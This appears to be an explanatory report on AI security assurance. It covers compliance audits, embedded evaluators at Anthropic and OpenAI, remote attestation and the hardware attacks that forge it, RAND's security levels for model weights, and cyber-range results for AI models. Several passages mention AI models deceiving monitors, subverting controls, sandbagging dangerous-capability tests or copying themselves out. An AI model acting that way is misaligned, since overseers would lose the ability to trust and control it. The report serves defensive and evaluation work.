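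Delve denied the allegations. According to TechInformed, it said that it does not conduct audits or issue fake reports, that independent licensed auditors issue every final report, and that customers may bring their own auditor. Delve told The American Bazaar that what critics called fake evidence was a set of templates. Within days it offered its customers free re-audits and independent penetration tests. In early April the startup investor Y Combinator asked Delve to leave its programme, according to *The Delve Scandal* (2026), a blog post by the compliance vendor Captain Compliance. These accounts do not establish whether the audits were genuine.

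One of Delve's customers was LiteLLM, whose software passes an application's requests to many AI models and therefore handles the keys to all of them. LiteLLM had twice hired Delve for its security certifications, Digital Today reported, citing TechCrunch. It was advertising SOC 2 Type II and ISO 27001 certification when credential-stealing malware turned up in its open-source release in late March. The malware does not show that the certificates were worthless, since a break-in can follow an honest audit. LiteLLM still dropped Delve, and Dholakia announced in *LiteLLM + Vanta* that the company would recertify through Vanta, a Delve competitor, and find independent auditors to verify the work.

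By early September LiteLLM had a new report. Its announcement, *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available*, describes the report as "validated by an independent auditor" but doesn't give the period or the systems covered. On 21 October LiteLLM's release pipeline built, signed and published a malicious version of the software. Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, traced it to a master key that the company had committed to a public repository in May. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reported that LiteLLM had noticed at the time and taken the file down but never revoked the key. The security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads of the malicious version.

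Replacing the compliance firm addressed the doubt about the paperwork, but even a scrupulous auditor could easily have missed this key, because it belonged to an internal tool and would not have appeared on a list of departing employees. An auditor might have caught it by asking for every secret the company had exposed in the past year and trying each one. Customers who receive a SOC 2 Type II report can look for such tests, because the report describes each test and its result. They can also check that the accounting firm is licensed and that the system description fits the product they are buying. Customers who read only the opinion page or the badge on the vendor's website learn very little.

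### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

A SOC 2 auditor checks whether a company followed its stated controls. The audit does not cover whether a model in training has learned to deceive its monitors, and few accounting firms could find out. Since October 2026, two AI developers have announced agreements that put outside researchers on their premises to study such questions.

Anthropic began with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. The company argues in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so evaluators should see the material and share their reasoned conclusions. Anthropic gave six METR staff equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026)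 emphasised in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic has no veto over what they publish. The company can, however, require redactions.

The first large test of those terms came on 5 November. METR spent eleven weeks on the work, with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, and conducted about fifteen interviews. It accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), which is also the source for the staffing figures. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, with a wide margin of uncertainty. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR had the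 right to disclose this, and it added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know how much they have to take on trust.

METR also used its freedom to disagree with Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In its May review of an earlier risk report, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but called the evidence for it inadequate. It found, for example, that Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a "no". A SOC 2 report would seldom contain such blunt criticism, because the auditor tests controls against criteria and does not assess the company's reasoning.

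Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions on 27 November. White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December and declined to give the committee the unredacted text, but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify.

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November with four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Apollo is sending six people for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert the controls on them (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire will examine the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own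 researchers. Mowshowitz remarks that this looks a lot like contract work (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026).

Apollo's publication terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, let OpenAI ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion. OpenAI may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may not publish what employees tell it in conversation unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo confirms it another way. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so. This rule protects OpenAI from an engineer's careless remark, but it also lets the company decide whether some of the most useful evidence becomes public.

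Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out its conditions in the most detail, and they are tighter than METR's at Anthropic.

| | SOC 2 Type II audit | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Question** | Did the stated controls work during the period? | How far is AI speeding up Anthropic's research, and with what risk? | How well do OpenAI's internal tests detect deception and similar behaviour? |
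| **Access** | Evidence about the controls in scope | Employee-like | A handful of models, with selected tests and transcripts; OpenAI rules on further requests |
| **Duration** | A period of months, usually repeated yearly | Eleven weeks for the November assessment | Six weeks from early December |
| **Payment** | The vendor pays a fee | None, apart from free use of models | None; OpenAI covers computing and equipment |
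| **Readers** | Customers, usually in confidence | The public, after redactions | The public, after redactions; a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the full version |
| **Main limit on reporting** | The vendor chooses the scope | Anthropic can redact non-public information | No results on internal-only models; OpenAI can request redactions |

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models matters a good deal because outsiders can't test those models themselves. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. In September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised employee-level access. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot as voluntary but argues that it falls short of that promise. Many safety researchers made the same complaint in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Transluce and OpenAI say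 they plan a broader assessment in early 2027, but they have not settled its terms.

Other critics doubt that even the Anthropic arrangement amounts to oversight. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, written a month before METR's team was announced, Gyges (2026) points out that METR's staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and work in a building that hosts some of them. Accountants with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. METR is also small, and Anthropic can end its access at any time, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its government examiners.

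SOC 2 auditors are paid by their clients, so an auditor who reports problems risks losing the fee. METR takes no money from the companies it evaluates, but it risks losing access to them. Auditors, however, have a licence, professional rules on independence and fixed criteria, so a regulator or another auditor can later judge whether they did the job properly. Embedded evaluators have little of this yet. Transluce plans to document its working conditions under AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, which would at least let readers compare arrangements.

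Evaluators with this much access also become part of what the company has to secure. In March 2026, attackers stole a key from METR and ran up a large bill on public models. In May, others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, and treated both incidents as near-misses. Its six staff at Anthropic now hold accounts that will need to be closed when they leave.

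## The view that a platform should prove its state by cryptography

A SOC 2 report that reaches the bank in March may describe how the vendor ran its platform the previous summer. Engineers who build confidential computing, and researchers who study how to verify claims about AI, want the bank to check the vendor's machine directly at every connection. They rely on the trusted execution environment, a part of a processor that isolates code and data from the machine's owner and can produce remote attestations. The vendor's administrators can still switch the machine off, but they aren't supposed to be able to read what it is processing or change its software unnoticed.

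Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* argues for this view at length. It describes the service Apple introduced in 2024 to handle iPhone requests too demanding for the phone. A model can only answer a request that has been decrypted, so the phone can't encrypt the request end to end, as it does a message to another phone. Providers often promise not to store what users send, but outsiders normally can't check, and a provider may break the promise by accident, for example if a new release adds routine logging or an engineer copies data off a live server during an outage.

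A signed measurement changes when the software changes, and anyone with the manufacturer's public key can check the signature, including a small firm that no vendor would let into its data centre.

### Remote attestation step by step

The Internet Engineering Task Force's *RFC 9334* describes a general design in which an attester produces evidence about itself, a verifier appraises the evidence, and a relying party uses the result to decide whether to trust the attester. Here the vendor's server is the attester and the bank is the relying party. The verifier can be the bank's own software or an outside service.

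The process starts from a hardware root of trust, typically a secret key inside the chip that ordinary software can't read. The manufacturer signs a certificate for the matching public key so others can recognise a genuine chip.

As the machine starts, each layer of software measures the next one before running it. A measurement is a hash, a short fingerprint of a file that changes if anybody alters even one bit of the file. The chip combines each measurement with the contents of a register that software can add to but can't set directly:

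new value = hash(old value, measurement)

A simplified example shows why this works. Let the register start at 0, and let each new value be the last three digits of 3 × old value + measurement. If the firmware, operating system and serving software measure 412, 85 and 903, the register goes to 412, then 321, then 866. If someone alters the operating system so that its measurement becomes 86, the register ends at 869, and a bank that expects 866 refuses to connect.

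The altered operating system runs before the serving software, so it could report a false measurement of that software. In the toy version, it could report 900 instead of 903 and bring the register back to 866. With a real cryptographic hash, nobody knows a practical way to find a number that restores the register, and guessing would take about 2^256 tries for a 256-bit hash. Tampered software can therefore misreport what runs after it, but it can't erase its own measurement.

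The bank then sends the server a fresh random number, called a nonce. The chip signs a message, called a quote, that contains the register's value, the nonce and a public key that the trusted execution environment has just generated. Without the nonce, a dishonest vendor could record a good quote in March and replay it in June.

The verifier checks that the signature leads back through valid certificates to the manufacturer, and that the nonce is the one the bank sent. It also checks that the chip's firmware is recent enough, and that the register matches published reference values. If any check fails, the bank sends nothing. Otherwise, it encrypts a session key with the public key from the quote, so only the environment that generated that public key can recover the session key.

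A company can also use attestation to protect its own secrets. Google Cloud's *Remote attestation overview* describes checking a machine before giving it access to protected resources. The bank could withhold the mail agent's database password until the agent's own server passed this check.

### One email from the bank

At 10:00 the agent needs the model to read an emailed change-of-address request. The bank's software sends a nonce, receives a quote and compares it with the reference values for the build that the bank tested in March. The values match, so the software sends a session key and then the encrypted email. The vendor's load balancer forwards the data but cannot decrypt it. The model's answer comes back over the same channel, and the agent updates the database. If the agent opens a new connection every hour, the bank repeats the check eight times a day.

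In June the vendor switches to a new model without telling anyone. If the measurements cover the weights, the register's value changes and the agent's next connection fails. The bank has detected a change that it would have relied on the vendor to announce under ETSI's provisions. It must either stop the agent until it has tested the new version or agree to accept any build that the vendor signs. The second option is much more convenient, but it means trusting the vendor again about what each build does.

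### Confidential GPUs

Large models run mostly on graphics processors (GPUs), which have their own memory and firmware, so a quote from the main processor covers only part of the machine. NVIDIA's confidential GPUs produce a second set of evidence. A developer's question on NVIDIA's forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, lists much the same steps: a nonce, signed measurements, a certificate check and a comparison with reference values for the driver and firmware. According to NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview*, the company stores the reference values and runs a remote service that verifies the evidence. A customer who uses that service relies on NVIDIA for the chip, the reference values and the verification.

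Some servers have still more parts to check. Google Cloud's *Remote attestation of disaggregated machines* explains that many of the company's machines contain several roots of trust, each measuring its own section of the machine.

Combining the evidence makes the check more fragile. Intel offers a service that verifies its own processor's quote, forwards the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA and returns one token covering both. If NVIDIA's service is down, Intel issues no token. A 90-minute outage could delay up to 180 of the bank's emails. The bank could let the agent carry on without a token, but then an attacker could avoid the check by making the service unavailable.

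Attestation can also raise false alarms. On certain GPUs, NVIDIA permanently disabled faulty memory channels so that customers could keep using the hardware. This changed the measurements, so attestation could fail even though there was no security fault. Staff who have seen a few false alarms may be quick to dismiss a real one.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute and its successors

In Apple's service, the user's device verifies the servers. It encrypts each request only to servers whose measurements match a release in a public log that Apple can add to but can't edit without detection. The servers have no general-purpose logging and no remote shell that would let an engineer inspect them, and they delete the user's data after responding. A bank that used such a service would have to keep its own record of prompts and answers.

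Apple promises to publish the software image behind each log entry within 90 days, or once relevant updates are available if that is sooner. A bad build could handle requests for up to three months before outside researchers could examine it. The log doesn't prevent this, but it stops Apple from later hiding which build it ran. The log's usefulness also depends on researchers checking it. Apple offers them tools and rewards, but it publishes only part of the source code, so they have to work largely from compiled programs.

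Users of the original service still have to trust Apple a great deal, because Apple designs the chip, approves the server software and writes the phone software that does the checking. In June 2026 Apple extended the service to Google's data centres, which spreads that trust among more companies. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes a design using Intel processors, NVIDIA GPUs and Google's Titan security chip. For any component that could leak user data if compromised, attestation must rest on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors. Apple also keeps a tamper-evident ledger of every Google machine in the fleet. Google engineers Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) add in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* that the two companies built an open-source version of the host software so that outsiders can inspect it. Apple planned to phase in the full protections during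 a summer preview.

Google's equivalent, Private AI Compute, gave outsiders less to check when it launched in November 2025. Google relied on an external auditor to validate the design and planned deeper independent verification for later. NCC Group (2025) reviewed selected components, including the transparency log and the relay that hides users' IP addresses.

In September, Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026) announced persistent memory that works across a user's devices. This is useful for an assistant, but it departs from Apple's rule that no user data remains after the response. A fault discovered later could expose stored history as well as the data the servers are processing at the time.

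### Signed models and build provenance

A matching measurement shows that the server is running the expected file, but not where the file came from. A publisher signs a model by hashing each of its files, listing the hashes and signing the list. Anyone who downloads the model can recompute the hashes and check the signature. The bank can add the same hashes to its reference values, so the same files are checked at download and on every connection.

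Signing used to depend on long-lived keys, which companies lose or leak. Sigstore, an open-source project, avoids most of this risk. The publisher logs in with an existing identity, such as its build system's account, and receives a certificate that lasts only minutes. Sigstore records the signature in a public log, which the publisher can watch for signatures it didn't make.

Build provenance adds a signed statement of which source code and build process produced a file. The usual scale for it is SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts). At build level 1, provenance exists. At level 2, a hosted build service generates and signs it. At level 3, the service also isolates builds from one another and keeps the signing key away from the build steps, so someone who controls one step can't forge the statement.

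Provenance works less well for model weights than for software. Outsiders can sometimes repeat a software build and compare the results, but few could afford to repeat a large training run, and those who did might get different weights because of small differences in the hardware's arithmetic.

LiteLLM's own pipeline built and signed the malicious October release, so customers who checked the signature would have learned, correctly, that the file came from LiteLLM, but not that it was malicious. Provenance helps investigators trace such a release afterwards, but preventing one requires control over who can start the pipeline and what goes into it.

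### Attestable audits of models

Developers don't want to give auditors their model weights, and auditors don't want to give their test questions to developers, who could train the model on them. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes running the test inside a trusted execution environment that neither side can look into.

Both sides verify a quote before sending in their encrypted material. The environment runs the test and releases a single overall result. It also signs a statement that ties the result to the hashes of the model, test code and questions, and publishes the statement in a public log. Later, another environment loads the model for users, checks its hash against the log and returns a signed statement with every answer. If an account number turned out to be wrong, the bank could show a regulator that the model that made the error was the one the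 auditor had tested.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which at the time could not use GPUs. They ran a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1 model on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks.

| | Inside the enclave | On an ordinary GPU |
|---|---|---|
| **Speed, in tokens (word fragments) per second** | 1.84 | 202 |
| **Cost per 100,000 tokens** | $5.80 | $0.12 |
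| **Accuracy on MMLU, a general-knowledge test** | 51.4% | 58.9% |
| **Toxic outputs** | 2.4% | 2.6% |

The enclave cost about 48 times as much per token as the GPU. Most of the difference came from running the model on an ordinary processor, which was 21.7 times as expensive as the GPU even without an enclave. If the bank's agent needed 200 tokens per email, the enclave would take about 109 seconds for each one, but a new email arrives every 30 seconds. Schnabl and colleagues expect confidential GPUs to reduce the overhead to perhaps five times.

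The accuracy gap matters more for what the audit can claim. The team compressed the model to fit it into the enclave's memory, which probably made it less accurate. The protocol can prove that a compressed model came from a particular full-sized one, but the signed score is for the compressed model and only approximates the full-sized model's score. Confidential GPUs would remove the need for compression when the model fits on one GPU.

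Everyone involved must also trust the chip's manufacturer. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the audit separately on several makers' hardware, so that users can choose which result to believe. This makes a result harder to fake, but it weakens secrecy, because breaking any one of the environments is enough to expose the weights and the questions.

### What a valid attestation leaves open

An attested platform would not stop the white-text email from earlier. The attestation quote would be genuine and the software would match its reference values, but the model would still follow the hidden instruction. Attestation identifies the code that is running but does not establish whether that code is safe. Google Cloud uses a hardware root of trust to ensure that its hosts run only known and authorised code, but that code can still contain an undiscovered bug.

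An attested benchmark score provides a little more information, because it measures some of the model's behaviour. However, it covers only the questions in the benchmark, and a model might deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities. The score would then be misleading even though its signature was valid.

A quote also doesn't establish who may lawfully use the model or the data. A thief could load stolen weights onto a genuine chip and obtain a valid quote for them. Similarly, the bank's quote doesn't establish whether the bank may process a job applicant's medical details. Defenders of attestation mostly accept these limits. They claim only that it lets customers check which software is running instead of relying on a promise.

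Even that narrower claim is in doubt, because data may not go to the server that was verified. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on attested TLS, which combines attestation with the encryption that protects ordinary web traffic. A client could verify a legitimate server and still end up encrypting its data to a malicious one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the evidence to the connection, and none prevented this. The affected systems include Meta's Private Processing, which handles AI requests for WhatsApp. An IETF working group is adding formal verification, meaning mathematical checks of a protocol's design, to its standards for attested connections.

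### Attacks on the hardware

Since late 2025, researchers have also broken the security guarantees of the chips themselves. The main targets were Intel's SGX and TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, the trusted execution environments on most cloud servers. Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed Battering RAM, and teams at Georgia Tech and Purdue published WireTap and then TEE.fail. All three attacks need physical access to the server. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) puts the cost of equipment for the first two at between $50 and $1,000.

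In the most damaging attack on remote attestation, *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extracted attestation keys from Intel machines that verifiers rated as fully up to date. Their equipment cost less than $1,000, compared with an earlier estimate of about $170,000. With a stolen key, they could sign any measurements they chose. According to a forum post, *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, one forged quote contained nonsense measurements and still verified at Intel's highest trust level. The team also passed NVIDIA's attestation while running AI workloads with no protection. A vendor with a forged quote like this could pass every check the bank makes and still read every email.

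Two attacks followed in September 2026. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, forged Intel TDX attestations with $159 of parts, excluding labour and development. *Mior* (2026) showed that an attacker who controls the host's software can forge AMD's attestation reports without any equipment. In November, The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) covered Mior and Skyfall, another attack that exposes data on AMD's platform.

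| | Access the attacker needs | Cost of parts | Guarantee that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Battering RAM** (2025) | Physical | Under €50 | Isolation of protected memory on Intel SGX and AMD SEV |
| **WireTap** (2025) | Physical | Up to $1,000 | Secrecy of data and attestation keys on Intel SGX |
| **TEE.fail** (2025) | Physical | Under $1,000 | Secrecy of attestation keys on Intel SGX and TDX, and of data on AMD SEV-SNP |
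| **DDRop** (2026) | Brief physical access, then control of the host's software | $159 | Isolation on Intel and AMD, and the accuracy of Intel TDX measurements |
| **Mior** (2026) | Control of the host's software | None | Isolation and the accuracy of attestation reports on AMD SEV-SNP |

Intel and AMD replied that they had never promised to stop physical attacks. Intel (2025) said that Battering RAM and WireTap fall outside the protection its memory encryption offers, a limit it had stated in 2021, and that it would not issue a CVE (an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities). Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) kept the same position. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) said that AMD planned no mitigations, for the same reason. The researchers reported the problem to NVIDIA in June 2025, and NVIDIA acknowledged it, according to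 Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves*.

The companies are right about what their technical documents say. But many customers buy confidential computing so that they don't have to trust the data centre's operator, who has physical access to the servers. KU Leuven names maintenance staff and government surveillance as realistic routes to a server. Mior also weakens the manufacturers' defence because an attacker can use it without touching the machine.

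Intel suggested that a stronger memory mode on newer processors could help against attacks like Battering RAM. De Meulemeester and colleagues found that this mode would protect other customers' machines from some of DDRop's tampering. They also found that attackers could still forge the attestation of a machine they had set up themselves, which could lead the bank to send its emails to an impostor.

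The practical remedies mostly involve finding out who physically controls the chip. Chuang and colleagues suggest that customers verify a machine's location or accept only listed processors. Flashbots, which develops software for the Ethereum blockchain, added a check that a machine is in Google's cloud. Apple's ledger of Google hardware has a similar purpose. Apple also requires two independent roots of trust, so a forged Intel quote should not be enough by itself.

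These remedies work only if the host guards its buildings, so the customer again relies on an organisation's controls. Apple (2025) also publishes a SOC 3 report, the public counterpart of a SOC 2 report, on how it provisions Private Cloud Compute hardware. For the bank, attestation still protects well against a careless release or a curious remote administrator, but it must be combined with an audit to protect against a technician with access to the racks.

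### Withdrawing trust in a stolen key

When a manufacturer such as Intel learns that someone has extracted an attestation key, it adds the key's certificate to a revocation list. Verifiers download the list from the manufacturer and reject any quote that depends on a listed certificate. The manufacturer can't delete the key from the attacker's computer, so the revocation takes effect at each verifier only when that verifier gets the new list.

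TEE.fail set up a bot that produced fake attestations with a genuine Intel key. Intel updated its revocation lists, and verifiers with the new list should reject the bot's output. But the sample verification tool that came with the bot used a stored copy of the old list and kept accepting the forgeries. If the bank's verifier fetched the list once a day, it could accept a revoked key for a full working day, or 960 emails. If it fetched the list once a week, it could accept the key for up to 4,800 emails.

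An online check is faster. NVIDIA's *API Documentation* describes a service that gives the current status of a GPU's identity certificate, which the bank could query at every connection. If the agent reconnects hourly, a revoked GPU could still process up to 120 emails before the next check. That delay of up to an hour is longer than the 15 minutes the bank allows when it revokes the agent's own access. The bank could meet that limit by reconnecting every ten minutes, but it would then depend on NVIDIA's service 48 times a day.

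A firmware fault affects every chip of a given model, and revoking them all would shut down much of the cloud, so manufacturers release corrected firmware and verifiers mark machines without it as out of date. NVIDIA can also revoke a particular driver or firmware version, and its *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* states that customers must stop using a revoked version.

Data centres need time to install fixes, so Intel describes how a relying party can allow a grace period. Intel publishes its verification data on two schedules, with "standard" running 12 months behind "early". A bank on the standard schedule could accept a machine for a year after the early data had marked it as out of date. Once a processor no longer receives security updates, Intel gives it no positive result from the next firmware recovery onward.

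None of these methods helps with a theft that nobody has noticed. According to KU Leuven, an attacker can carry out Battering RAM without leaving a trace. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it can't update the memory encryption on existing processors with new firmware, so the underlying problem will remain on those processors. After Intel revokes one stolen key, an attacker with access to another server can extract a second key, and verifiers will accept it until somebody reports it.

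## The view that security should match the strongest likely attacker

When Intel and AMD responded that they don't promise protection against physical attacks, they at least told customers which attacker was excluded. Most lists of controls omit this information. For example, the bank can truthfully say that it encrypts its stored emails. That encryption would stop a thief who steals a disk, but not an administrator who holds the key.

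The American research organisation RAND and many security staff at AI developers think a platform's owner should first identify the strongest likely attacker and then choose controls to stop that attacker. They mostly apply this to the weights of the most capable models, because nobody can recall a stolen copy.

According to RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, while a thief with a model's weights could run it for less than half a cent per thousand tokens. At least one leading model had already leaked permanently by then. In VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, OpenAI says it gives outsiders access to its most capable models through an online interface to keep control of the weights.

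NIST lets each organisation set the values in its own controls, as the bank did when it chose 15 minutes for revocation. RAND accepts this for a company that mainly bears its own losses. But if a stolen model could help someone attack a power grid, most of the harm would fall on people who had no say in the developer's security targets.

### Thirty-eight ways to steal a model

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including eight senior security staff from companies that develop the most capable models, and listed 38 ways to steal model weights. Many are familiar, such as phishing, unpatched software and a forgotten copy on a badly protected server. Others include bribery, an armed break-in and a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker remote control of a device. RAND included an attack only if it found evidence of real use or enough experts vouched for it.

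The researchers then sorted attackers into five groups, from one person with a few days and up to $1,000 to a state operation with a thousand people and up to $1 billion. With the experts' help, they scored from 1 to 5 how feasible each attack on an ordinary technology company would be for each group. If an attack scores above 1 for a group, the security level meant to stop that group has to include a defence against it. Eight of the attacks score 1 for the three weaker groups and higher for states, so a company worried only about criminals can leave out defences against them.

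| Level | Outside attackers it should stop | Insiders | Independent layers of defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **SL1** | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Not covered | No set number |
| **SL2** | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Not covered | No set number |
| **SL3** | Criminal syndicates, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies | Covered | Two |
| **SL4** | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Covered, with a stricter programme for staff who can reach the weights | Four |
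| **SL5** | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Covered, with supervised physical access for everyone | Eight |

The scores roughly represent the middle of expert opinion. The experts mostly agreed about weak attackers but disagreed about states, whose operations often stay secret for years. RAND thinks its assessments may well understate the threat because of this secrecy. It is also more cautious about the top level, saying only that a system there "could plausibly be claimed" to stop the relevant attackers.

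### How the controls tighten

RAND calls a layer of defence independent if it should hold even after every other layer has failed. If layers fail independently, a criminal group with a one in five chance of breaking each layer would get through two layers 4% of the time. A state with a one in two chance per layer would get through two layers 25% of the time, four about 6% and eight about 0.4%. These figures would not hold if one administrator had the keys to several layers, which is partly why insiders matter so much from SL3 upwards.

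The limits on what may leave the servers change even more. At SL2, a developer keeps weights on servers and monitors copies. At SL3, nobody may read the weights directly from a networked machine, and researchers who need to run their own code on the weights use a server with restricted output. RAND's example limit is 1 GB per researcher per month. At that rate, one researcher would need 1,000 months to copy a 1,000 GB model.

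RAND gives fifty accounts as an example of a cap, but one attacker who controlled all fifty could copy the model in 20 months. The attacker might not need the whole file, because a model often still works with its weights rounded to four bits each. RAND advises developers to assume that the useful part is at most a tenth of the full size, which fifty accounts could copy in two months. RAND also suggests a combined limit of 1% of the weights per year, under which copying a tenth would take ten years. The fifty-account example is consistent with that limit only for a far larger model, so a developer who copied the monthly quota without calculating how quickly their own model could be taken could end up with little protection.

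At SL4, hardware rather than software enforces the limit, for example through a low-bandwidth cable, and the limit applies to every connection, including those that serve customers. RAND gives 5% of the weights per year as an example, or 50 GB for the same model, but says the figure needs more research. At 960 emails a day, 200 tokens per email and about four bytes per token, the bank's agent would receive about 0.2 GB of text in a year of 250 working days, so one protected copy of the model could serve about 260 such agents. A busy vendor would need many protected copies or a looser limit.

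At Security Level 5 (SL5), the developer keeps every copy of the model's weights that isn't serving customers on a network with no outside connection, and several people must approve anything that leaves that network.

### Insiders

SL2 doesn't defend against insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. At SL3, RAND would let at most 50 people work directly with the weights on an isolated network, and at most 20 make copies. Staff with access to the weights would go through extensive screening every six months, and at least two people would approve any change to sensitive code. The developer would also give an outside team an employee's credentials and pay it to try to steal the weights.

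These measures also help against outsiders who have taken over an employee's account. None is certain to catch a patient employee, but colleagues often notice warning signs. RAND cites a US Department of Defense finding that in almost 40% of cases in which an employee was convicted of taking data, people had seen worrying behaviour before the arrest.

### Work on the fifth level

RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group founded in March 2025, is trying to change that and has more than 50 participants, including decision-makers at AI labs, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published the group's first *SL5 Standard for AI Security* in March and updated it in June. Its 43 controls are written as an overlay on NIST's catalogue.

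The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so. This first version therefore concentrates on buildings, hardware and staff, which take years to arrange. For example, a data centre's distance from the road is fixed once it is built, whereas developers can patch software quickly.

Some of the engineering problems are unsolved. The task force doesn't know whether any long-distance network link between two sites can be secured against a state. If none can, developers would have to move large amounts of data on physical media, which could make it impractical to train one model across distant data centres. Commercial AI chips are another gap because their threat models exclude physical attacks.

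*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study, proposes a national programme to reach that level. Nevo points to the threat from states and from weaker attackers whom AI will increasingly help. In July 2026, RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* applied the 2024 study's method to developers' research methods and design knowledge, and found 44 ways to steal them. A rival may need only a short conversation or a glance at a screen, which no bandwidth limit would prevent.

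### The attackers that developers leave out

Several developers have policies that tie security to what a model can do. Anthropic's May 2025 policy was unusually explicit about attackers. Its ASL-3 security standard, which Anthropic first applied to Claude Opus 4 that month, was meant to protect against criminal groups, corporate spies and most employees. It excluded state programmes that target the company with novel attacks. It also excluded "sophisticated insiders", which included employees with access to systems that process the weights. RAND's similarly named SL3 does cover those employees. Anthropic did adopt one of RAND's main ideas, a limit on the bandwidth leaving the systems that hold the weights.

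Google DeepMind's 2025 framework used RAND's security levels directly. It recommended roughly SL2 for a model that could give substantial help with cyberattacks, and roughly SL4 for one that could automate the work of the company's own AI research teams. If Google followed RAND's definition of SL2 and added nothing to it, a model secured at that level would have no planned defence against insiders.

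A model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real systems without human help, or if, given only a broad goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said that it could not rule out this level of capability and that it had scaled up its security controls to match.

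Developers that sign the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, agree to name the attackers they defend against. The list must include insiders, non-state outsiders and any other attackers the developer should expect given its models' capabilities. The code treats a model that tries to copy itself out as a kind of insider. States aren't specifically required on the list, so each developer has to decide when a model is valuable enough to attract them. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a paper from the think tank FAI, lists both states and sophisticated insiders as threats to data centres that train the most capable models.

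### The December 2026 network test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, a range that imitates a small, weakly defended company. AISI reported that the model finished the range in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps.

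AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Unlike the earlier range, Zero Energy had no deliberately planted way in. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models had compromised the network in every completed run.

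| | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-6.2 Astra** | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| **GPT-6 Astra** | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| **GPT-5.6 Sol** | None | – | – |

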